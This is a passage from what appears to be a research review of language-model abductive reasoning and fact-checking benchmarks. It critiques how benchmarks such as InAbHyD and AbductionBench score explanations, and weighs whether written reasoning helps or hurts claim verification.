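The third explanation, training data, has been only partly tested. The small model that reached 100% on UniADILR's abductive items after training had probably learned a sentence pattern. Luo and colleagues also used training data to explain high scores on abduction. Until someone measures how much abductive reasoning the training text contains, the explanation fits both high and low scores.

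### Proposing the simplest explanation

RECV supplies the hypothesis as the claim, so it cannot show whether models can come up with explanations themselves. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this ability with InAbHyD, a set of over 2,000 computer-generated puzzles. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal.

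A program builds a hierarchy of invented kinds of creature, gives each kind some properties and members, and then hides some of the facts. The model sees the remaining facts and a list of observations, and has to supply the hidden facts. In one puzzle, all dalpists are brown and liquid, all gergits are dalpists, and all gergits are rainy. Pamela is rainy, liquid and brown. "Pamela is a gergit" explains all three observations, whereas "Pamela is a dalpist" doesn't explain why she is rainy.

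Working out what kind of creature Pamela is takes abduction. Sun and Saparov class other puzzles, which ask for a property shared by a whole kind, as induction, and those that ask for a link between two kinds as both induction and abduction.

They score each answer in three ways. Weak accuracy requires the hypotheses to explain every observation. Strong accuracy requires them to match the hidden facts exactly. The third score, quality, measures how economical the explanation is:

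q(H) = (Σ n(h) / |H|) ÷ (Σ n(h\*) / |H\*|)

Here H is the model's set of hypotheses, H\* is the set of hidden facts, which are the ideal hypotheses, and n is the number of times a hypothesis serves as a premise in explaining the observations. The score is the average n over H divided by the average n over H\*, or zero if any observation remains unexplained.

Sun and Saparov illustrate the score with real animals. Three hidden facts (Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, all rodents are mammals) explain nine observations, three each, so their average use is 3. If a model replaces the rodent rule with "all rats are mammals", which explains two observations, and "all squirrels are mammals", which explains one, the average use falls to 9/4 and the quality to 0.75. If it also adds the unnecessary rule "all cats are hairy", which applies to one observation, the average falls to 10/5 and the quality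 to 0.67.

A model could also offer the nine observations themselves as hypotheses. Sun and Saparov accept an observation as a valid but poor explanation of itself, so this answer would pass the weak accuracy test with a quality of about 0.33.

### Results on InAbHyD

When one fact was missing and the tree had a single level, every model scored above 80% on all three kinds of puzzle. Scores fell as the tree grew. The 2025 version of the study tested five models on puzzles with several missing facts. Adding a second level raised the average number of missing facts only from 3.0 to 3.5, but accuracy dropped from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o.

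At four levels, with about 47 given facts and 20 observations, the weakest models explained all the observations (weak accuracy) in only about a fifth of the puzzles, and strong accuracy and quality were very low for all of them. Copying out the observations would have given 100% weak accuracy. The models' hypotheses often failed to cover the evidence, which is a more basic failure than choosing a clumsy explanation. A later version of the study adds GPT-5.4 and o3 and reaches the same overall conclusions.

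The purely abductive puzzles were the easiest of the three types. On four-level trees with one missing fact, Gemma 3 27B explained all the observations in nearly 50% of the puzzles about an individual's kind, but in only about 10% of those about links between kinds. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can find a kind with the right property by searching the list of facts, without understanding the tree. If so, the size of the structure a model must track matters more than whether the inference is abductive.

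Sun and Saparov also read the faulty answers and describe five common errors.

| Error | Hidden fact | Model's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a link | Dalpists are rompuses | Rompuses are dalpists |
| Adding a redundant rule | Every gomper is rainy | Every gomper is rainy; every dropant is rainy |
| Repeating an observation | Each gwompant is a borpin | Shirley is a borpin |
| Inventing a kind | Mary is a yimple | Mary is a dolphant |
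| Confusing an individual with a kind | Frank is a lompee | Lompee is Frank |

The second and third errors lower a model's quality but not its weak accuracy. In the third, the model resembles the strict fact-checker because it only restates the evidence.

A low quality score does not always indicate a fault, however. Sun and Saparov treat simpler hypotheses as more probable, but "all rodents are mammals" implies that rats and squirrels are both mammals, so it cannot be more probable than those two narrower rules together. A model that offers the narrower rules is making the safer guess but gets a lower score. The scoring makes sense within the puzzles, because the program that generates them is more likely to hide one general rule than two matching narrow ones. Outside the puzzles, quality is closer to what Lipton called loveliness, how much understanding an explanation would provide, than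 to likeliness, how probable it is. Lovely explanations may suit scientists looking for general laws, but fact-checkers need likely ones.

*Is it reasoning or just a fixed bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models may not weigh the alternatives at all. It adapts puzzles from InAbHyD and reports that, for most models, accuracy on one-hop and two-hop problems added up to roughly 100%. A model that always generalized to the same level would produce this result, because it would be right whenever the best answer lay at that level and wrong otherwise. This is one informal experiment, but it suggests that a good score on one type of puzzle may reflect a fixed bias.

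Showing models eight solved puzzles with trees the same size as those in the test improved strong accuracy and quality on the larger trees, but showing them eight of the simplest solved puzzles made little difference. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has greatly improved models at mathematics, but it brought only moderate gains here. Sun and Saparov point out that a checkable reward is hard to define when several answers are acceptable.

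### Recognizing an explanation and producing one

Salimi and colleagues drew the 27 datasets in *AbductionBench* from ten fields, including medicine, detective stories and cloud computing faults. In 21 of the datasets, the model receives all the evidence at once. In five it has to ask for evidence, and in one it receives the evidence in stages. Each dataset contributed 50 items. The researchers left out datasets that current models had already mastered, so the average scores (25% to 60% when models answered directly) are a poor measure of how good models are at abduction in general.

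Two of the datasets test models both on choosing the right explanation and on writing one, and models scored much higher at choosing. On ART, the story dataset, scores averaged 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for writing. On e-CARE, which asks about everyday causes, they averaged 82.8% and 47.5%.

The scoring probably accounts for much of this drop. A written answer counted only if another language model judged that it named the same cause as the reference answer. In one ART item, a man's wife has a public holiday off and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The correct option is that they went cycling by a lake. An answer that they had spent the day gardening would explain the evening equally well, but would probably score zero. The more lenient judge in the same group's survey approved 94.0% of GPT-5.4's explanations. Models may therefore be much better at proposing plausible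 explanations than *AbductionBench* suggests, and may score poorly because their explanations differ from the ones the dataset's writers chose.

Choosing is also harder when more than one option may be right. Allowing several answers lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average. The loss ranged from 4 points for Qwen 3.5 27B to 28 points for the 2-billion-parameter version. Salimi and colleagues suggest that a model can pick a single answer by ranking the options, but needs a reliable level of confidence in each option to pick a set. This explanation supports the idea that models, at least small ones, handle uncertainty badly. But some of the loss would occur anyway, because there are more possible sets of options than single options.

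### Using the evidence

Salimi and colleagues also had a judge model split the written reasoning into steps and score each step. The table compares right and wrong answers from three of the larger models, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supplied observations used | 0.72 | 0.61 |
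| Comparisons between hypotheses, as a share of those possible | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Share of steps that consider the correct answer | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Variety among the hypotheses raised | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Point at which the final answer first comes up | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In failed attempts, the models used somewhat less of the evidence and compared fewer of the candidates. Their hypotheses were more varied than in successful attempts, so the models did not lack ideas. The third row partly restates the result, because a model that never considers the correct answer can hardly choose it.

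Failed reasoning chains contained more hedging and more changes of direction in the middle than successful ones did. This is some evidence against the view that models fail at abduction because they express too little doubt. However, hard cases probably cause both hedging and mistakes, so the comparison does not show that hedging is harmful.

Failed chains also contained more unresolved contradictions, even in the first steps. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. Salimi and colleagues call this difference the earliest signal of an eventual error. It would not work as an early warning, though, because nobody can identify such a step until the conflicting one appears. Early steps also have more later steps that could contradict them.

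The paper's example is a mystery about a stolen book. In one attempt, GPT-5.6-Luna blamed a boy called Rusty in its first sentence because the thief had left a note in a chapter Rusty cared about. It then interpreted the other clues to fit that answer. In another attempt, it correctly blamed Uncle Ezra, a practical joker and the only person who controlled the hiding place. The faulty attempt does not clearly contradict itself, so it is a better example of settling too early on one striking clue than of self-contradiction.

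A model can settle on an answer early and still be right. On a different mystery, the same model named the culprit in its first step in one attempt and in its last step in another, and was right both times. Settling early is a mistake when the model doesn't test its guess against the rest of the evidence.

In a third mystery, someone stabs a customer, Louis, in a department store fitting room. A salesman sees Louis alive at 10:36. Justin enters the fitting room at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04, and the salesman finds the body at 11:10. GPT-5.6-Luna identified Justin as a likely suspect, raised the possibility that he was a red herring, and suggested checking the security footage. It then answered "Ed", who had left the fitting room before Louis was last seen alive. The model collected the relevant facts but never used them to rule anyone out.

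The prompt may have contributed to the error, because it described these puzzles as "designed so that the obvious reading is usually wrong", and Justin was the obvious suspect. The model's call for security footage resembles the reluctance that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues describe, and here too the model had to answer without the evidence.

The judge's scores also warrant some caution. In a murder mystery with two suspects, Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly chose Clara after noting in its last step that nothing placed the other suspect, Homer, at the scene. That is a good reason to choose Clara, but Salimi and colleagues treat the correct answer as disconnected from its reasoning. They acknowledge that they reviewed only samples of the judge's output and did not evaluate it systematically.

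### The CLIMATE-FEVER scores

*AbductionBench* includes CLIMATE-FEVER, the source of most of RECV's abductive items. Salimi and colleagues classify it as a selection task about how far evidence supports a scientific claim, so the options are probably the dataset's verdicts. The eight models averaged 60.6% when they had to pick one option and 56.1% when they could pick several. Jev, a commercial system that chooses from a list without writing text, scored 62.0%.

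The older models in RECV got about 80% of their 500 CLIMATE-FEVER claims right, but they had only two verdicts to choose from, "supports" and "refutes". The lower average in *AbductionBench*, 60.6%, suggests that its sample includes the "not enough information" claims that RECV left out. The average is also lower because half of the eight models are very small. With only two options, 60.6% would be a poor result, since always answering "supports" would be right for 71% of RECV's sample. *AbductionBench* used only 50 claims, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 73%.

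### Keeping the first answer

RECV gives models all the evidence at once, so it cannot show whether they revise their answers when more arrives. To test this, Salimi and colleagues adapted AthenaBench, a cybersecurity dataset in which the model has to name the group behind a series of attacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, which arrive over four to six turns. The model names one group after every turn and has access to all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

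Models named the same group at every turn in 78.5% of the 400 episodes. Their first answer was right in 74 episodes and their final answer in 79. After seeing more evidence, they corrected only 7 of the 326 wrong first answers, about 2%, and changed 2 right answers to wrong ones. Changing answers more often did not by itself improve accuracy. Qwen 3.5 2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right at the end.

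Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. It probably is in part, but there are other reasons to keep an answer:

- The evidence always arrives in the source's order, and each case includes a profile of the group and its motives. If this profile comes first and is the most informative part, the later evidence may give little reason to switch.
- A model that knows little about hacking groups cannot move to the right answer, however willing it is to revise.
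- The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning as far as possible, and seeing its own earlier answers may encourage a model to repeat them.

Reversing the order of the evidence would help separate these explanations. If the final answers changed, the models would be giving too much weight to whatever they saw first; if not, ignorance would be the more likely cause. Comparing them with models that receive all the evidence in one turn would also show how much the instalments reduce accuracy.

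Anchoring of this kind can't explain the errors on RECV, where there is no earlier answer to keep. It would matter for a fact-checker that updates its verdict as reports come in on a breaking story, such as the rumours in PHEMEPlus.

Models were also poor at deciding what evidence to look for. In the tasks where they could ask questions or run tests, the judge considered only 35% of first actions relevant to the correct answer. Episodes that began with a relevant action ended correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. Actions became less relevant as episodes went on, with Gemini-3.8-Flash's share of relevant actions falling from 52% at the start to 25% later. Some of this decline occurs because only the harder cases last long enough to have late steps. The link between relevant first actions and correct answers may also exist only because a model that understands a case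 better does better at both.

### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tests whether models can trace odd behaviour back to its cause. Its framework, Elenchos, starts with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a small language that represents all computation as applying functions to inputs. A program may secretly change some of the system's rules. The model compares the original with the possibly altered copy, decides whether anything has changed, and, if so, identifies the changes.

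Finding the cause of an error is harder than noticing the error. Suppose a calculator adds one to every product, so it shows 3 × 4 = 13. The answer is clearly wrong, but the fault could be in the multiplication or in a display that adds one to every result. A second test, 3 + 4 = 7, rules out the display. Now suppose the calculator also makes every sum one too low. It then gives the correct answer, 14, for 3 × 4 + 2 because the two faults cancel. Finding both requires testing multiplication and addition separately.

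The frontier and mid-tier models Steiglechner and colleagues tested often recognized that a system had changed but struggled to identify how. The models did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. Because the models choose their diagnosis from a fixed set of possible changes, the difficulty lies in choosing informative tests and working out which combination of changes fits all the results, rather than in inventing hypotheses.

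Something similar may happen with RECV's abductive claims. The easy part is noticing that the evidence does not state the claim, just as it is easy to notice that 13 is wrong. The model still has to work out what would explain the evidence and whether the claim is the best explanation. A model that stopped after the first part would refute most of the claims that the evidence only makes likely. The comparison is loose, because an abductive claim may not have a definite right answer, as a problem in a changed formal system does.

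Steiglechner and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget improved models' performance on Elenchos only modestly, though they describe this result as preliminary.

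## What written reasoning does to each kind of error

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is a common remedy for reasoning errors. In RECV, this left the average deductive error rate almost unchanged and raised the abductive rate from about 34% to 44%. One might have expected it to help most with abductive claims, where the model has several explanations to weigh.

### Verdicts with and without a rationale

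The study by Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues includes six pairs of settings that differ only in whether the model wrote a rationale. The table shows the error rates averaged over these pairs.

| Dataset and item type | Verdict only | Rationale first | Change in points | Pairs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, deductive | 11.3% | 9.3% | −2.0 | 1 of 6 |
| VitaminC, abductive | 30.6% | 33.3% | +2.8 | 4 of 6 |
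| CLIMATE-FEVER, deductive | 10.5% | 14.9% | +4.4 | 6 of 6 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER, abductive | 31.5% | 46.2% | +14.8 | 6 of 6 |
| PHEMEPlus, deductive | 20.1% | 20.0% | 0.0 | 2 of 6 |
| PHEMEPlus, abductive | 43.1% | 46.3% | +3.2 | 4 of 6 |
| All three, deductive | 14.1% | 14.7% | +0.6 | |
| All three, abductive | 33.8% | 44.0% | +10.2 | |

Rationales reduced errors on VitaminC's deductive items, especially for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose error rate fell by about 4 points. Writing a reason may make a model compare the claim more carefully with the short evidence. Of the 17 extra abductive errors in an average pair, 15 were on CLIMATE-FEVER. Abductive errors on the other two datasets changed by about one item each, which could easily be noise.

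Some of the paper's figures for these changes are unreliable. It reports a 9.96-point improvement for GPT-4o on VitaminC's deductive items when the prompt has worked examples, but the error rate fell only from 10.43% to 8.94%. The average loss of 7.5 points it reports on VitaminC's abductive items leaves out the two pairs that improved.

The largest change was for GPT-4 without worked examples on CLIMATE-FEVER's abductive items, where the error rate rose from 20.59% to 47.06% (21 errors to 48). Only 14 of the claims were refuted, so GPT-4 must have rejected at least 34 supported ones, at least 13 more than before. If all the errors were rejections and the supported claims' probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, as assumed earlier, GPT-4's threshold for answering "supports" would have risen from about 0.62 to about 0.77.

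One possible reason is that a model that has to justify its verdict looks for evidence to cite. In the ferry example, the easiest justification is that the evidence never mentions a cancellation, whereas a model that answers at once may respond more to how well the gale warning and the refunds fit the claim. This would also explain the extra deductive errors on CLIMATE-FEVER, where the relevant evidence is often implicit. No one has tested this explanation on RECV.

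On CLIMATE-FEVER's abductive items, GPT-4o made 34 errors when asked for only a verdict, 43 when also asked for a rationale, and 57 when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Claude made 41, 54 and 58 errors. Even the step-by-step prompt asked for only one sentence of reasoning, which leaves no room to list rival explanations, so these results are weak evidence about what longer reasoning would do.

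### Sensible rationales, wrong verdicts

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues also compared the models' rationales with those of the human annotators, using 100 items from each dataset. One of their measures, factual consistency, relies on a model that detects contradictions between sentences. A rationale scores close to 1 if none of its sentences contradicts the human one. (The printed formula gives higher scores for more contradiction, but the results treat higher as better, so this is probably a slip.)

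Averaged over the nine rationale settings, the scores were

- 0.88 on VitaminC, 0.92 on CLIMATE-FEVER and 0.88 on PHEMEPlus when the verdict was right;
- 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 when it was wrong.

Rationales that preceded a wrong verdict therefore contradicted the human ones only slightly more than those that preceded a correct one. But two rationales can lead to opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. On the Pluto claim, a model could note, as the paper's own explanation does, that the evidence covers only Neptune, then answer "refutes" without reasoning further. Its rationale would be accurate and would agree with the human one up to the step that decides the verdict.

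With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o's rationales had the highest or joint-highest consistency on all three datasets, but the model still got 57 of CLIMATE-FEVER's 102 abductive items wrong.

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues interpret the scores as showing that models often fail to use a reasonable rationale, but also that wrong verdicts usually result from incorrect reasoning. The scores are compatible with both interpretations. The researchers also caution that a rationale may be a plausible story rather than the real reason for the verdict. The prompts put the rationale first, so the model could draw on it, but nothing forced the verdict to follow from it.

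It is also unclear which items the comparison covers. According to the paper, at least three models had misjudged each item, so the nine settings should have been wrong on at least a third of the sample on average. But the paper also reports perplexity (how predictable a text is to a language model) for right verdicts, wrong verdicts and both together. On VitaminC, these three figures are consistent only if each setting got between 10 and 16 of the 100 items wrong. The sample was therefore probably closer to a random one, and the scores for wrong verdicts are based on about a dozen rationales per setting.

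The researchers found the closest match with human rationales on deductive items, but their tables do not separate deductive items from abductive ones. A random sample of 100 VitaminC items would include only about six abductive ones.

### When spelling out the steps helps

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues tested eight newer models with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for a chain of thought. The table shows the models' average accuracy on seven of the datasets.

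| Dataset | Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR | Find the missing fact in an artificial theory | 38.6% | 62.4% | 7 of 8 |
| ProofWriter | List every fact that would complete a proof | 28.9% | 40.2% | 7 of 8 |
| MedCaseReasoning | Write a diagnosis | 34.8% | 40.7% | 7 of 8 |
| ART | Choose between two explanations | 81.5% | 87.3% | 7 of 8 |
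| UNcommonsense | Explain an unlikely outcome | 63.9% | 57.5% | 0 of 8 |
| Matter to Mechanism | Propose a mechanism in materials science | 52.9% | 47.2% | 3 of 8 |
| UniADILR-HGc | Produce a hypothesis in a formal system | 32.0% | 23.5% | 3 of 8 |

Chain of thought helped most when the model could reach the explanation by chaining facts together. On NeuLR, Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 13.3% to 68.0%. The 68.0% may be somewhat inflated, because Salimi and colleagues scored only completed chains of thought, and the Qwen models often failed to finish theirs. But Gemma-4-E2B, another small model, rose from 28.0% to 62.0%. The larger models did fairly well without written steps and gained less.

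Salimi and colleagues conclude that chain of thought often hurts open-ended hypothesis generation, and the results on UNcommonsense and Matter to Mechanism fit that conclusion. Scoring against reference answers may contribute, since a model that reasons at length may settle on an equally good explanation that differs from the reference. However, the largest drop they cite is on a formal task scored by exact match, UniADILR-HGc, where Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40.0% to 2.7%. A drop that large could come from formatting errors rather than worse reasoning.

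*LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares direct answers with a two-step method on puzzles that require finding a pattern, averaging accuracy over the models tested. In one type of puzzle, the model sees a grid of shapes with the last one missing. It can either name the missing shape directly or first state the rule, such as "size shrinks along each row", and then apply it to the last row. The paper calls the direct answer induction and the two steps abduction and deduction, although its "abduction" is close to what Peirce called induction, because the hypothesis is a general rule behind several examples.

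| Task | Answer format | Direct answer | State the rule, then apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | Choosing | 55.7% | 59.1% |
| Word analogies | Writing | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Image analogies | Choosing | 38.9% | 53.9% |
| Shape grids, written as symbols | Choosing | 28.6% | 37.7% |
| Shape grids, written as symbols | Writing | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| Functions on lists of numbers | Choosing | 45.0% | 52.9% |
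| Functions on lists of numbers | Writing | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| Translation into an invented language | Choosing | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Translation into an invented language | Writing | 29.7% | 27.1% |

Stating the rule helped whenever the model chose from a list, but hurt when it had to write an answer that required applying an exact rule. The researchers found that models were much worse at stating a complex rule precisely than at following one. They also suggest that a long rationale interrupts the series of examples, which a model may otherwise continue without stating the pattern. An approximate rule does less harm when the model chooses from a list, because it is often enough to pick the right option.

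The two-step method also helped more on harder puzzles. On the analogies, it raised accuracy by 8 points on easy questions and 12 on hard ones. On the invented language, it lowered accuracy by 6 points on easy sentences and raised it by 10 on hard ones.

Claim verification is a choice between fixed answers about a text, so these results would lead us to expect a small gain from written reasoning on RECV, not the loss on CLIMATE-FEVER. One difference is that each puzzle has a single correct answer, which a good rule identifies. Judging an abductive claim also requires deciding how much support is enough, and writing out the evidence does not settle that.

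### Longer traces and harder questions

Within *AbductionBench*'s datasets, accuracy was lower when chains of thought were longer. On inputs under 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. Accuracy could also be low with very short chains. Gemma-4-31B scored 18.4% with one step and 78.6% with six.

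A correlation between longer reasoning and errors does not show that length causes errors, because models write more on hard questions. In *LogiDynamics*, for example, OpenAI's o1 used about 1,950 tokens on easy list-function problems and about 7,000 on hard ones.

Suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and that a model correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, however much it writes. If it writes short chains for 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, its short chains will be right 78% of the time and its long chains 42%. This 36-point drop is larger than GPT-5.6-Luna's, even though length has no effect on accuracy in this example.

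Salimi and colleagues found the same decline among short, medium and long inputs, but a short question can still be hard. They also note that long chains scored below the direct-answer average for two of the three models. This comparison is unfair to long chains because they come mostly from hard questions, while the average covers all questions.

The researchers ran every question three times, so they could compare longer and shorter chains on the same question. That comparison would still be inconclusive, since a model may write more because it is already confused. A better test would fix the number of steps in advance.

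GPT-5.6-Luna retracted an earlier step in only 1 of 684 traces, which gives some reason to doubt that extra steps repair mistakes.

### Models trained to reason

*ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checking system built on Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched off. The system got 75% of 100 AVeriTeC claims right with reasoning on and 54% with it off. Turning reasoning off only while the system summarized evidence, or only while it judged the claim, lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points. Turning it off for planning or for combining the evidence lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

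Training seems to matter even for very small models. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. On LLMAggreFact, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each verdict, so guessing scores 50%) of 78.1%, compared with 57.5% without the reasoning step. But prompting the untrained version to think step by step made it less accurate than answering directly. If the 57.5% comes from a model trained to write rationales but made to skip them, the comparison exaggerates how much the rationale itself contributes.

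Reasoning can also make a model less influenced by how plausible a sentence sounds. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models' comprehension of sentences with nested clauses. At the fourth of six levels of complexity, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions from 87% to 97% for plausible sentences and from 53% to 93% for implausible ones. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences, so reasoning does not reliably reduce belief bias.

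The effect on caution may be the most relevant to abduction. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with reasoning on and off on factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer over 58% of questions with reasoning off, and gave more false answers with reasoning on, partly because it attempted more questions. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, abstaining from 75% of them when it did almost no reasoning. Reasoning made these models more likely to answer, whereas RECV's one-sentence rationales seem to have made models less likely to accept a claim. The tasks are very different, however, because the factual questions came without evidence to judge.

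None of these tests separates deductive claims from abductive ones. Their results make it likely that reasoning models would do better on RECV overall, but are weak evidence about whether the gap between the two kinds of claim would narrow.

### Arguing both sides before the verdict

Several prompting methods require a model to make a case for each verdict before it chooses:

- *CRAVE* (2025) has a model reason once as if the claim were true and once as if it were false, and then decide between the two rationales. The idea is that the rationale for the correct side is usually more thorough and convincing.
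- *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) has a model write a justification for supporting the claim and one for refuting it. In a final step, the model compares them and may not consider any other evidence.
- *ART* (2026), which has no connection to the story dataset, has a model generate supporting and attacking arguments, score them and compare them in pairs.

This could counteract the most common abductive error on CLIMATE-FEVER. In the ferry example, arguing for "refutes" would require explaining why the company refunded every ticket if the ferry sailed. Pointing out that the evidence does not mention a cancellation would no longer be enough.

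*LogiDynamics* provides some evidence that comparing hypotheses helps. Accuracy improved as the model generated up to five candidate rules and chose among them, but fell with ten, because the extra candidates added little variety and made the choice harder. Checking and revising a rule usually stopped helping after one round. GPT-4o was an exception on the list functions, where the two techniques together raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 61.6%, using 25 times as many tokens. Comparing hypotheses is easier in these puzzles than in fact-checking, because a model can test a rule against the examples, whereas rival explanations of a news story may all fit the evidence.

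When a model argues both sides, it may choose the more persuasive explanation over the more likely one, because a fluent model can write a persuasive case for almost anything. If the final step excludes the original evidence, as in *Entailed Opinion Matters*, the model also cannot check whether the justifications report it accurately.

The definitions of the verdicts also matter. One prompt in *Entailed Opinion Matters* reserves "true" for claims that the evidence completely supports and "half" for claims that mix accurate and inaccurate details. Neither label fits a claim that is probably true as a whole, so a model could correctly conclude that a cancellation best explains the refunds and still have no suitable label for the claim.
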